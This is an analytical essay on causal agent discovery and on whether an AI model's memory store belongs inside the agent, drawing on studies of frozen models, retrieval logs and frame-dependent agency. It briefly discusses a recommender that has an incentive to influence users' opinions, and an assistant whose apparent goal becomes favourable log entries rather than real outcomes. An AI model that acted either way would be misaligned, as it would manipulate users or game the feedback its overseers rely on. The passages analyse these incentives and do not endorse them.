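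The arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy meets both conditions. U has no children, so there is nothing to cut, and the policy still responds to q. To cut D, the mouse's choice, off from X, the side it ends up on, we make the floor so slippery that the mouse lands on each side with probability 0.5 whatever it chooses. Both directions then lead to the cheese with probability 0.5, so changing q no longer affects the policy.

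To cut the mouse's position (X) off from whether it gets the cheese (U), we put the cheese on each side with probability 0.5. The mouse then has the same chance of getting the cheese wherever it goes, so its policy stops responding to the iciness (p). The arrow from the iciness to the policy is therefore not terminal.

Another example from Kenton and colleagues shows why an arrow has to meet both conditions. A recommendation system chooses content to maximise the clicks predicted by a user model that engineers built from past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the past clicks would be different, and so would the model's predictions. The mechanism of the predicted clicks therefore responds to the mechanism of people's opinions. But it would respond even if the predicted clicks had no effect on anything, so this arrow isn't terminal, and the algorithm correctly doesn't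 classify the prediction as a decision.

The arrow still matters for safety. An earlier analysis used a graph without mechanisms and concluded that such a system had no incentive to influence people's opinions. The mechanised graph has a path from the way people's opinions change, through the predicted clicks, to the system's policy, so under this reading of how engineers built the model, the system adapts to the way its recommendations change people's opinions.

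Algorithm 2 uses the terminal edges to identify agents. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects their mechanisms, whichever way the edges point. The mouse example has one terminal edge, from Ũ to D̃, so it contains one agent, with decision D and utility U.

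### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues call the result a game graph, which is a causal graph with labels for decisions, utilities and the agents they belong to. Their Theorem 1 states that the two algorithms recover the correct game graph under five assumptions:

- Every agent has at least one decision and one utility. Paths from its decisions to its utilities connect all of them into one group, and no such path connects the group to another agent's.
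- However we change the mechanisms, every agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in every situation, given the other agents' policies.
- If several policies are equally good, an agent always chooses between them by the same fixed order of preference.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
- An experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes through any deterministic function.

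The fixed order of preference matters when the floor is completely slippery and both directions are equally good. Without it, the mouse might happen to switch direction just as we changed q, and we would mistake the switch for a response.

The proof relies on the experimenter's freedom to choose functions. If a decision has a path to its agent's utility, the experimenter can make each variable on the path copy the one before it. Choosing 1 then gives a utility of 1 and choosing 0 gives a utility of 0, so the agent chooses 1. If the experimenter then reverses the last step, choosing 0 becomes better and the agent switches, which reveals the terminal edge.

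These are strong assumptions, since few real animals or learning systems find the best policy after every possible change. According to Kenton and colleagues, Algorithm 2 can find a decision under weaker conditions. The graph must include the utility or a variable through which the decision affects it, and the agent must be able to respond to some change that alters its best policy. But under these conditions, the algorithm may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

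The theorem also assumes a system that is already a game with agents in it. It shows that the algorithms would find those agents, but not that every physical system that passes the test is an agent. To conclude that, we have to accept the paper's definition of an agent. The paper's first abstract describes an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. The 2023 journal version adds "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions" (reprinted in Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*).

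### Two cases the method gets wrong

Kenton and colleagues consider the assumption about separate groups the most restrictive, and give two examples that break it.

In an assistance game, a human and a robot share a utility, which the human knows and the robot has to infer from the human's actions. Because all their decisions serve this utility, terminal edges connect them all, and Algorithm 2 treats the human and the robot as one agent. This is a serious limitation for studying AI systems, since the algorithm would also merge a user with an assistant that fully shared the user's goals. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition on how the decision rules depend on one another might separate the two agents, but leave this to future work.

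The method can also miss an agent whose decision doesn't affect its own utility. Suppose an employer cares only about how much work gets done and promises a bonus for good work. The employer pays the bonus after the work is finished, so the payment can't affect the work, but the rule for paying it can, because the worker adapts to the rule. When Algorithm 1 tests whether the employer's policy responds to what the employer values, it holds the worker's policy fixed, which removes the only way the rule could help the employer. Algorithm 2 then labels both the bonus and the employer's utility as chance variables.

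Kenton and colleagues believe that Algorithm 1 gives the right mechanised graph in both of their examples, and that the mistakes arise when Algorithm 2 converts it into a game graph.

### One system with one or two agents

The number of agents can also depend on how much detail the graph includes. Kenton and colleagues show this with an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The critic estimates the reward for each possible action, and the actor chooses an action using these estimates. The action changes the state of the environment, which determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is higher the closer that estimate is to the actual reward:

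critic's utility = −(actual reward − estimated reward)²

Suppose the critic estimates a reward of 0.8 for one action and 0.3 for another, so the actor chooses the first. Now we change the environment so that the second action earns 0.9. If we hold the critic's estimates fixed, the actor keeps choosing the first action, because nothing it responds to has changed. If we let the critic adapt, it raises its estimate for the second action, and the actor switches. There is therefore an arrow from the environment's mechanism to the critic's policy, but no direct arrow to the actor's. Each policy has a terminal edge from its own utility and none from the other's, so the algorithms find two agents.

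If we include only the action, the state and the reward, the algorithms find one agent, which acts to get the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both graphs as accurate, at different levels of detail.

However, a graph that includes the critic's estimates but doesn't treat the actor as an agent is a mistake. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that such a graph looks reasonable, but a standard analysis of it would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, when it is trying to influence both. The algorithms prevent this mistake by identifying the actor's choice as a decision.

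In the forum discussion, Kenton expected that simplifying a graph could change the number of agents and which variables count as decisions, but not whether there is any agent. Kenton had no results to support this, but the paper allows that the level of detail may affect whether the method finds agents. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether something is an agent depends on the modeller's frame.

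### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat turns on a heater when a room gets cold. If we changed the heater so that it cooled the room instead, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

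"Discovering Agents" applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. During training, the system adapts to the way its actions affect the world. Developers usually freeze the policy when training ends, after which it generally can't adapt. The training process is therefore an agent, but the policy it produces usually isn't, even if it plays chess very well.

This result is surprising because many people would call the chess program an agent and its training part of its history. Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. But the result also means that whether a system counts as an agent depends on how much of its past we include.

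Humans are an easier case, because they adapt within their own lifetimes, often as soon as someone tells them about a change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest treating adaptation as a matter of degree. When the climate gets colder, a species may grow thicker fur over many generations, while a person puts on a coat. Experiments could measure how fast a system adapts, how well, and to how many kinds of change. The researchers think language models can probably adapt even by learning from others, because the models learn from human text in training and people can teach them some things in a prompt.

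### What counts as a mechanism?

So far, we have assumed that we know which variables are mechanisms. In the forum discussion, Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of agents, objects that we have no rule for dividing a physical system this way. We would need to know what counts as a policy and which of its causes represent the influence of the system's actions, because an action can't retroactively change the policy that produced it. Carey asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Carey doubts that such questions have objectively right answers, and concludes that the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

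*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two co-authors with the paper, makes a similar criticism, that what makes a variable a mechanism is "left undefined". We can describe the same mouse with ordinary variables only, or call some of those variables mechanisms. The algorithm finds an agent only in the second description, although the causal relationships are essentially the same in both.

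MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need mechanism variables. It models a system as pursuing a given goal more or less reliably, and scores how much better this model predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does. A mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, while one that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. However, the measure uses only the system's behaviour in its usual conditions, so it can't reliably distinguish a real goal from something that accompanies it. They suggest that interventions like those in *Discovering Agents* might solve this problem.

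Tom Everitt, another co-author of both papers, agrees with Carey that the method relies on dividing the variables. But Everitt replies that a repeated game provides a natural division. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* shows how this works for a program that repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward:

1. Draw two rounds, each with a choice, a reward and their mechanisms. The policy in round two depends on the choice and the reward in round one.
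2. Remove round one's choice and reward from the graph. The mechanism that produced the reward in round one used to affect the policy in round two through that reward, and now has a direct arrow to it.
3. Merge the mechanisms of the two rounds. To intervene on a merged mechanism, we change it in both rounds, and to observe it, we look at round two.

The result is a terminal edge from the reward's mechanism to the policy, so Algorithm 2 identifies the choice as a decision and the reward as a utility.

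Everitt says the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects its designers' decisions. Everitt would like to define "proper agents", which don't just inherit their agency from whatever made them. A human would qualify, because a human can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. Everitt describes these ideas as half-developed.

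Everitt also thinks the work is valuable mainly because it clarifies what we mean by an agent. It does this by describing an experiment that we could run in principle, even if not in practice. Carey accepts that the definition brings some clarity, so they disagree mainly about whether the experiment is well defined for a physical system.

Everitt's reply works well when a system faces the same situation many times and learns only between rounds. Otherwise, someone has to decide how long a round is. Suppose the mouse now crosses several icy squares in each trial and walks more carefully after slipping on the first one. If a round is a whole trial, the mouse has followed a single policy, which includes walking carefully after a slip. If a round is a single step, the slip has changed its policy.

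## What does causal agent discovery say about the model and its store?

Kenton and colleagues' method labels variables as decisions, utilities or chance variables, but it doesn't identify an agent's physical parts. In the mouse example, the mouse's choice and getting the cheese belong to the same agent. This means only that the choice serves that goal, not that the cheese is part of the mouse.

To learn anything about the store, we therefore need an extra rule for reading the labels. A natural rule is that something is part of the agent if the policy adapts only when we count that thing as part of the policy. Similarly, the paper treats the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. No published source applies the method to a retrieval store, so this rule and the results for the example below are new.

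### A log of past trips

Suppose the travel assistant books one of two trains for each trip. The payoff U is 1 if the traveller arrives on time and 0 otherwise. The direct train is on time with probability q = 0.9, and the cheap train with probability 0.5. The model's weights are frozen, and its store is a log of which train it booked for each trip and whether that train was on time. We want to know what happens if q falls to 0.1.

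For each value of q, we start with an empty log. The assistant alternates between the trains for the first 2,000 trips, so the log holds 1,000 results for each. After that, it books the direct train unless the cheap train's on-time rate in the log is at least 0.1 higher. When q is 0.9, the logged rates are close to 0.9 for the direct train and 0.5 for the cheap one, and the assistant books the direct train. When q is 0.1, the direct train's rate is close to 0.1 and the cheap train's is still close to 0.5, so it books the cheap one.

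The alternation matters because an assistant that had only ever booked the cheap train would have no results for the direct one, so changing q would not affect its bookings. Emptying the log matters too, because if it still contained 1,000 results from when q was 0.9, the direct train's average would take about 1,670 more trips on it to fall to 0.4. An experimenter who stopped earlier would see no change and might conclude that the assistant can't adapt. A similarity search could make this worse because, as Luo and colleagues point out, outdated records can still look relevant.

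### The log as part of the policy

The simplest graph has only the booking A and the payoff U, with an arrow from A to U. The mechanism Ũ sets how punctual each train is, and the mechanism Ã is the assistant's policy. We follow the paper's procedure for repeated choices, which treats whatever the system learned in earlier rounds as part of its policy, so the log is part of Ã.

An arrow between mechanisms is terminal if the policy still responds when the payoff affects nothing else, and stops responding when the booking affects nothing. We can check each step:

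- Changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the booking from direct to cheap, so there is an arrow from Ũ to Ã.
- The payoff has no children in this graph, so there is nothing to cut and the first condition holds.
- To cut the booking off from the payoff, we make both trains equally punctual. The log then shows nearly equal rates, and the assistant books the direct train whether both trains are on time 90% of the time or 10%. The policy no longer responds, so the second condition holds.

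The arrow is terminal, so the booking is a decision, the payoff is a utility, and the method finds an agent.

The last step would fail with a short log. Suppose the log contained only ten results for each train, and both trains were on time half the time. The cheap train would have the better record by chance in 41% of logs, and the assistant would book it in those cases. But if neither train were ever on time, the records would always be equal and the assistant would never book the cheap train. Its policy would differ between two situations in which its choice makes no difference, so the arrow would not be terminal and the method would not detect the agent. With 1,000 results for each train, the cheap train would lead by 0.1 by chance in fewer than one log in 100,000.

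Real language models might fail this step even with a long history. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose repeatedly between two options that gave rewards equally often. They almost always started with the first option, and early rewards made them stick to it. In one setting, Gemini 2.5 chose the first option 61% of the time on average, with a spread of 44 percentage points, compared with 18 for people. The method needs the model to have a fixed rule for ties, and a model whose choice between equal options depends on early luck doesn't have one.

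### The log as a separate variable

Now we give the log its own variable M, so that the graph is M → A → U. Its mechanism M̃ determines how likely each possible log is, and Ã is only the model's rule for turning a log into a booking. The probability of a booking is a sum over possible logs m:

P(A) = Σ P(M = m) · P(A | M = m)

When the log was part of the policy, Ã determined this whole sum. Now M̃ determines the first factor and Ã the second. Changing q affects only the first factor, because the weights are frozen.

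| What we vary | What we hold fixed | What happens | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | The log's contents | The model reads the same log and books the same train | No arrow from Ũ to Ã |
| The log's contents | q | The booking may change, but the rule for reading the log does not | No arrow from M̃ to Ã |
| q | The model's rule | The log shows a different on-time rate for the direct train | Ũ → M̃ |
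| q, after making the model ignore the log | The model's rule | The log still changes | Ũ → M̃ is not terminal |

The log responds to the payoffs whether or not anything reads it, so it fails the second condition, as the predicted clicks did in the paper's recommendation example. There are no terminal edges, so the method finds no decision, no utility and no agent. The result is the same if the assistant's bookings determine which results enter the log. This adds an edge from Ã to M̃, but the edge isn't terminal, because the bookings still enter the log when the model never reads it.

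This test is arguably unfair, because changing q while holding the log fixed gives the model false records. The paper's theorem assumes agents that would know about the change and stop trusting the log, which a frozen model can't do. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method would find an agent here if there were one.

People would fail the same test. If the trains became less punctual but a traveller's memories were kept as they were, the traveller would still book the direct train. So if we gave all of a person's memory its own variable, the rest of their policy would look as fixed as the model's. Kenton and colleagues regard people as clear examples of agents, so they have to treat human memory as part of the policy. This is some reason to treat the log as part of the model's policy too. But this argument uses the parity principle again, and it already assumes that the model and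 its log are the right things to compare with a person.

### Writing as a decision

The log above records the same facts no matter how they are used later. Suppose instead that the model can save only one fact about each trip, either whether the train was on time or whether it was quiet. Later it reads its notes and books the train with the better record.

If travellers stop caring about punctuality and start caring about quiet, a model that writes notes with later use in mind will start saving the fact about quiet instead of the one about punctuality. There is therefore an arrow from the payoff's mechanism to the rule for writing. If we stop the notes from affecting later bookings, neither fact is more useful than the other, and a model with a fixed rule for ties no longer responds to the change in preferences. The arrow is terminal, so writing counts as a decision under causal agent discovery.

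Something has to adapt the writing rule, and it can be a system other than the model that makes the bookings. *From Player to Master* (2026) describes MemoPilot, which uses reinforcement learning to train the updates to a memory that a frozen model reads while playing games. In a poker game, the frozen player scored −1.36 without memory, −0.48 when told the opponent's true strategy, and 1.04 with the trained memory. So the trained system learned to write something more useful to this player than an accurate description of the opponent.

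If we apply the method to such a system during training, the memory update is the decision and the frozen player's move is a chance variable. The decision then affects the goal through the player, which has the same role as the icy floor in the mouse example. This reverses the usual picture, in which the model is the agent and the store is part of its surroundings.

*Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) also gives evidence that writing can matter more than reading. The researchers trained a neural memory, then repeated the training without a learning signal for what to write. The second system could still learn what to attend to in its memory, but it lost most of the first system's advantage over the pretrained version.

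If the writing and the booking both adapt to the same payoff, the method assigns them to one agent, even if two separate models do them. It likewise merges a human and a robot that share a utility.

### Including training

Finally, we return to the graph in which the log is separate, but count the model's training as part of its policy. Suppose engineers train the model on the trips' payoffs. We make each change to q before training starts and hold the log's contents fixed throughout. If q is 0.1, the model learns to book the cheap train whatever the log shows, so there is again an arrow from Ũ to Ã. This arrow disappears when both trains are equally punctual, which makes it terminal, and the method therefore finds an agent.

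The log is a chance variable here, and the agent uses it as information. If we reversed every entry before training, the model could learn to read the log backwards. The log would then affect the policy, but only because it is useful for booking trains.

For a real assistant, the result depends on what the training rewarded and when it happened. If engineers trained the model on users' ratings, a change in the trains' punctuality would affect the weights only if it changed the ratings. If they trained it before the railway opened, the change would not affect the weights.

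| Description | Decision | Utility | Role of the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log merged into the policy, weights frozen | Booking | Payoff | Part of the policy |
| Log separate, weights frozen | None | None | Chance variable |
| Writing adapts to later use, reader frozen | What to write | Payoff | Holds the result of the decision |
| Log separate, training included | Booking | Payoff | Chance variable |

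The result of the extra rule for reading the labels therefore depends on whether we include training. With frozen weights, the policy adapts only if the log is part of it, which favours placing the store inside the agent. If we include training, the policy adapts even without the log, so the rule no longer supports this placement.

### How the choice of variables changes the result

Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the real utility is missing from the graph, its parents get the utility label. If the real decision is missing, its children get the decision label.

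They illustrate this with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. If all three are included, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision. If correctness is left out, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes the utility. All three descriptions are reasonable, since we might say that someone chose a blueprint to get correct readings, chose a thermometer to get correct readings, or chose a blueprint to get a certain thermometer.

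The labels differ between versions of this example, but every version contains an agent. This fits Kenton's expectation that simplifying a graph doesn't affect whether it contains any agents. The payoff log is a counterexample, because the detailed graph has no agent but leaving out the log produces one, even though both graphs give the same probability for every booking and payoff.

An agent needs a variable that adapts because of its effects. In the detailed graph, the log adapts, but would do so even if it had no effects, while the model's rule has effects but never adapts. Merging them gives a single policy that adapts because of its effects. In the paper's actor-critic example, by contrast, the actor and the critic each meet this condition separately, so changing the level of detail only changes the number of agents. Whether the log example contains an agent therefore depends on the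 frame, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues about agency more generally.

Engineers use both kinds of description, sometimes in the same paper. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, describe a system that stores reusable instructions and code, which it revises after failures. They write its policy for choosing an action a in situation s with store M as:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

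Here c is a retrieved item, μ is the rule for retrieving it, and p is the frozen language model. As the store M changes, the policy π(a | s, M) changes for the same situation s, although p doesn't. But the mathematical proofs also use an enlarged state x = (s, M), which makes the store part of the situation that the policy responds to.

A defender of the method could choose between the descriptions by counting anything that carries information from one round to the next as part of the policy. This convention follows the paper's treatment of repeated choices and puts the log inside the policy, but it could also make a user's memory part of the assistant's policy, which few people would accept. Suppose there is no log, and the user remembers which trains were late and tells the assistant before each booking. The graph is the same, with M now standing for the user's memory, so the convention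 would count that memory as part of the policy too.

With a shared log, the result also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the assistant learns from a log that contains only colleagues' trips. If one mechanism sets the trains' punctuality for everyone, the method finds an agent as before. But if the assistant's trips and the colleagues' trips have separate mechanisms, changing the assistant's payoffs doesn't affect the log. Changing the colleagues' payoffs does affect the assistant's policy, but it would do so even if the assistant's bookings had no effect on anything. The method therefore finds no terminal edge and no agent.

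Adding a variable can also change the agent's apparent goal. If we put the log back into the policy and add a variable F for the entry that reports whether the latest train was on time, F becomes the utility and the actual payoff becomes a chance variable. This is because the assistant would start booking the less punctual train if we swapped the entries for "on time" and "delayed", and it would stop responding to the trains' real punctuality if the entries didn't depend on what actually happened. Under this description, the assistant aims for good entries rather than punctual trains. The store's newest entry is now the utility, while its older entries are part of the policy.

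### Learning within the context window

The same problem arises without a store, because a frozen model can also learn from the text in its context window. Suppose the assistant books twenty trips during one conversation and sees the result of each. After several delays, it switches to the cheap train.

We can describe this as a fixed policy, a rule that turns any transcript into the next booking. The rule already includes switching after several delays, so it doesn't adapt. We can also treat each booking as a separate round and the transcript so far as part of the policy. Then the policy changes during the conversation, and the method can find an agent. The transcript has the same role as the log, except that it normally disappears from the model's input when the conversation ends.

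Kenton and colleagues' remark that a frozen policy generally isn't an agent therefore relies on the first description. This weakens the case for placing the store inside the agent, because under the second description a frozen model is an agent even without a store. The store would still let the system adapt across many conversations instead of only within one.

A system can respond to its context without being an agent on the second description. Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and always runs towards it by reflex. If we move the cheese from mostly right to mostly left, the mouse will mostly run left. But it will still run towards the cheese when the floor is so slippery that its choice has no effect on where it ends up, so its response isn't terminal and the method finds no agent. The assistant with the log passes this test because it learns from the results of its bookings. If both trains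 are equally punctual, the log gives it no reason to switch.

Experiments show that frozen models adapt unevenly within a single context. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, and halfway through, the researchers reversed the odds so that the previously worse option paid off 80% of the time. Centaur adapted weakly and inconsistently, and in some runs not at all.

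Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three groups of tools that could do the same scheduling task. Only one group was reliable at a time, and which one was reliable changed without warning during a 90-turn session. Some branches of the experiment left the reliable group unchanged, so Ye could separate the effect of the change from the effect of time. One measure is the probability that tool calls drawn at random, one from each period after a change, all went to the group that was reliable at the time.

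When the prompt also told the model to reuse whatever had just worked and switch after a failure, this probability rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Two less capable models hardly improved. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 often called the reliable group alongside the others, so its low initial score doesn't mean it was failing at the task. Still, the instruction changed how well the same weights adapted, so the unit that adapted has to include the prompt as well as the model.

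### Frozen models that improve through a store

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested whether a store lets a frozen model improve over longer periods. All three work for the company that makes the memory system they tested. Their agents attempted 97 simulated banking tasks four times each. All the agents could search about 700 policy documents, so the baseline was a read-only store rather than no store. Agents with the memory system could also write lessons to a second store after each attempt. In one condition they were told only whether they had succeeded, and in another they also received the correct solution after a failure.

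| Tasks solved by Mistral Large, out of 97 | First attempt | Fourth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Told only whether it succeeded | 5 | 14 |
| Given the correct solution after a failure | 9 | 23 |

Without the writable store, the model solved 6 tasks on the first attempt and showed no upward trend. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 26 tasks to 48 with corrections, but without the writable store its score also stayed flat. Since the weights never changed and each attempt was a new conversation, only the store could carry what the system had learned.

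These results support the facts behind the first description of the payoff log, that the model adapts when it can write to its store and does not when it can only read it. But we would also expect these results under the second description, in which the store changes and the model's rule for reading it stays fixed.

Tablan and colleagues then gave each model read-only access to the store the other had built. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% without any writable store to 28.9% with Claude's, and Claude's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's. The lessons were therefore useful to a model that had not written them. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) reports a similar result on a spatial reasoning test, where a memory bank built by a larger model raised a smaller model's accuracy from 54.1% to 63.5%.

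The evidence that the system adapts is that its score rises from one attempt to the next while it can write to the store. A higher score with a store does not by itself show adaptation. When Claude read Mistral's unchanging store, it did better from the first attempt but had no way to improve further.

The transfers do show that what the system learned can be separated from the model that learned it. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) notes that a store may accumulate records for years while developers replace the models around it. Its experiments separate the model that writes the memory from the one that later reads it. If adaptation is what makes something part of the agent, it is unclear which agent the store belongs to, since the model reading it may not have written any of it.

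Moving a store can change behaviour as well as skill. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave simulated characters the memories of another character that had become authoritarian. All the characters ran on the same language model. The memories changed the recipients' answers slightly more than the authoritarian character's persona did, a difference of 0.037 on the study's measure. All twenty comparisons used the same authoritarian character, so the result may not generalise.

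In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared learning in the context with learning in the weights. They tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four environments, such as a code repository and a database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

| What could change between tasks | Average success |
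|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| The weights, through reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| The record of earlier attempts in the context | 43.5–49.4% |
| Both | 47.4–51.6% |

The ranges cover four rules for choosing which attempts to keep. The system could adapt through its record or its weights, and the record was more effective on average, though weight updates alone did slightly better on the database tasks. Updating the weights didn't always help, since another update method lowered the average to 27.1%.

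The two routes also affected each other. When the model had only the record, it looked up less information about its environment, but on database tasks it increasingly submitted answers without running a query to check them. Reinforcement learning largely restored these checks, and the model kept reusing what it had learned about the other environments. In terms of the payoff log, training changed the rule for reading it, and that rule stays fixed when the weights are frozen.

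Other experiments show that a store can fail to help or even make performance worse. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that dedicated memory systems don't reliably improve learning, and that keeping recent history in the context beat several of them. In one study it covers, a language model repeatedly condensed the stored text. Performance rose at first, then fell below that of a system with no memory. A store can therefore change with experience without the system adapting in a useful direction.

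How a system revises its store also matters. Zhou and colleagues compared their full system with a version that could retrieve stored skills and receive feedback but couldn't improve the skills. On new questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, the full system answered 38.7% correctly and the limited one 17.9%. The difference was smaller on another test, GAIA, where the full system scored 66.0% and the limited one 52.3%. GAIA's questions had little in common, and the system never used most of the skills it had improved in training.

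Removing a store from a system designed around it can leave the system worse off than one that never had a store. *AdaMEM* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves past attempts from a store and uses them to write a strategy for its current task. Without the store, the agent still wrote strategies, but many were based on misunderstandings. It completed 34.8% of simulated household tasks, while a simpler agent with no memory completed 45.2%. This result shows that the rest of the system relied on the store, but a system can rely just as heavily on something outside it, such as a web search.

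None of these experiments with stores fully tests Kenton and colleagues' definition, because the tasks rewarded the same actions throughout. Researchers could change the bank's rules after the store has filled up and observe whether the agents adapt their behaviour. They would also need a condition in which the agents' actions don't affect the outcome, to check that the behaviour then stops responding to such changes. Even a clear result would fit both graphs of the payoff log, because the two graphs give the same probabilities for what the assistant does.

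## Does moving the boundary change anything that can be measured?

Moving the boundary changes some quantities, even though everything the assistant does is the same in both graphs of the payoff log. The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning, whose mathematics starts by dividing everything into an agent and its environment.

### Four properties that depend on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues start from a common philosophical definition. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that we can't check for any of these properties without making a choice first:

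- A person holding a stick may use it both to feel and to act, so we could draw the boundary around the person or around the person and the stick.
- A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But a causal test for the source of an action depends on which variables we include.
- A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 °C could have exactly that as its goal. Even a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.
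- A fixed rule that maps inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

A frame is a set of four such choices. Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, and they call the choices arbitrary. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames to future work.

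This conclusion is stronger than the claims that support it. Those claims are that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, that the choice of variables sometimes determines whether a graph contains an agent, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. All three could be true even if some systems were agents in every reasonable frame.

Each property required for agency can depend on the frame even if agency itself doesn't. Suppose a system has a goal but doesn't adapt in one frame, and adapts but has no goal in another. It isn't an agent in either frame. Abel and colleagues could reply that we may combine the goal from one frame with the adaptation from the other, but that works only if we can choose a frame for each property separately. Kenton and colleagues' method doesn't allow this, because a single choice of variables determines both the decisions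 and the utilities.

### Are the choices arbitrary?

Even if every system had several frames, the choice between them might not be arbitrary. A car might weigh 1,200 kg alone and 1,500 kg with its trailer. Both figures are correct, and an engineer checking whether a bridge will hold has good reason to use the larger one. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may differ in kind from the other three properties, because choosing it means choosing which system to ask about. On this view, the model and the model with its store are two systems, and measurements of one don't contradict measurements of the other.

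Abel and colleagues also suggest selecting frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. This would rule out many of their own examples. One of them, a reward of zero for everything, is consistent with any behaviour, so it doesn't help predict what a system will do. To see whether we could also use this principle to decide which side of the boundary the store is on, we need a case where we can calculate the predictions.

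### Remembering one bit

In a new two-turn task, the assistant first receives a bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the system copies it into the store. In the second turn, the user asks what the bit was. The model carries nothing over from the first turn, but the search program retrieves the bit and the model repeats it. The system scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it always scores 1.

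Now consider the best possible memoryless policy, which is a rule that chooses an action from the current observation alone. If the store is outside the agent, the observation in the second turn consists of the question and the stored bit. The rule "repeat the stored bit" then scores 1. If the store is inside, the agent observes only the question. A memoryless policy has to answer 0 with some fixed probability p, whatever the bit was, so its expected score is:

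0.5 · p + 0.5 · (1 − p) = 0.5

The system runs the same way whether we count the store as part of the agent or part of its environment. If the store is part of the agent, the agent has a memory, so the limit on memoryless policies doesn't apply to it. If we allow policies that use all past observations, the best score is 1 under both descriptions.

Researchers have long used both boundaries for this kind of design. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, describes a cart that carries loads between two places but can't see whether it is loaded. One bit of external memory solves the problem. The paper calls the learning component, which receives the bit as input, the "internal agent", and the component and the bit together the "entire agent". *The Act of Remembering*, by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), makes the memory part of a "memory-augmented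 environment". *Memento* (2025) includes a bank of past cases in its definition of an agent built on a language model.

The boundary can also affect how we count time. In one design that Peshkin and colleagues describe, writing to memory takes a step of its own. Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards, so with a discount factor of 0.95 per step, an extra step for writing reduces the value of any later reward by 5%. Peshkin and colleagues suggest not discounting these steps, which in effect treats writing as internal to the agent.

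Changing the memory itself has effects wherever the boundary is drawn. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested agents that had to press a button to switch off a downward pull and then reach a cookie. The agents couldn't see whether the pull was on. Those with a memory bit they could set freely didn't learn to solve the task consistently. They could record that the pull was off before they had pressed the button. Agents did better with a memory that could store only observations they had actually made.

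If we select frames by their predictive power, we have a good reason to include the store in our description. Someone who knows only the question will predict the assistant's answer correctly half the time, while someone who also knows the stored bit will always be right. But the predictions are the same whether we treat the bit as something the agent observes or as part of its internal state.

Explanatory power doesn't settle where the boundary goes either, because it depends on what we want to explain. If two copies of one model give different answers, we would naturally say that they received different inputs from their stores, which places the stores outside the boundary. But when an assistant can still report the bit after engineers replace its model, we would naturally say that the assistant remembered it, and this treats the store as part of the assistant.

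### Values and guarantees

Reinforcement learning programs often estimate the value of an action, which is the total reward expected from taking it in a given state and acting as well as possible afterwards. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that this value depends on where we draw the boundary. Programs that play video games often shrink the screen image before processing it, and we can treat the shrinking as part of the agent or as part of the game. The program does the same calculations either way. But the states are the original images if the shrinking is part of the agent, and the smaller images if it is part of the game, so the correct values generally differ.

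In the task with the bit, the value of answering 0 is either 1 or 0 if the current observation includes the stored bit, and 0.5 if it includes only the question.

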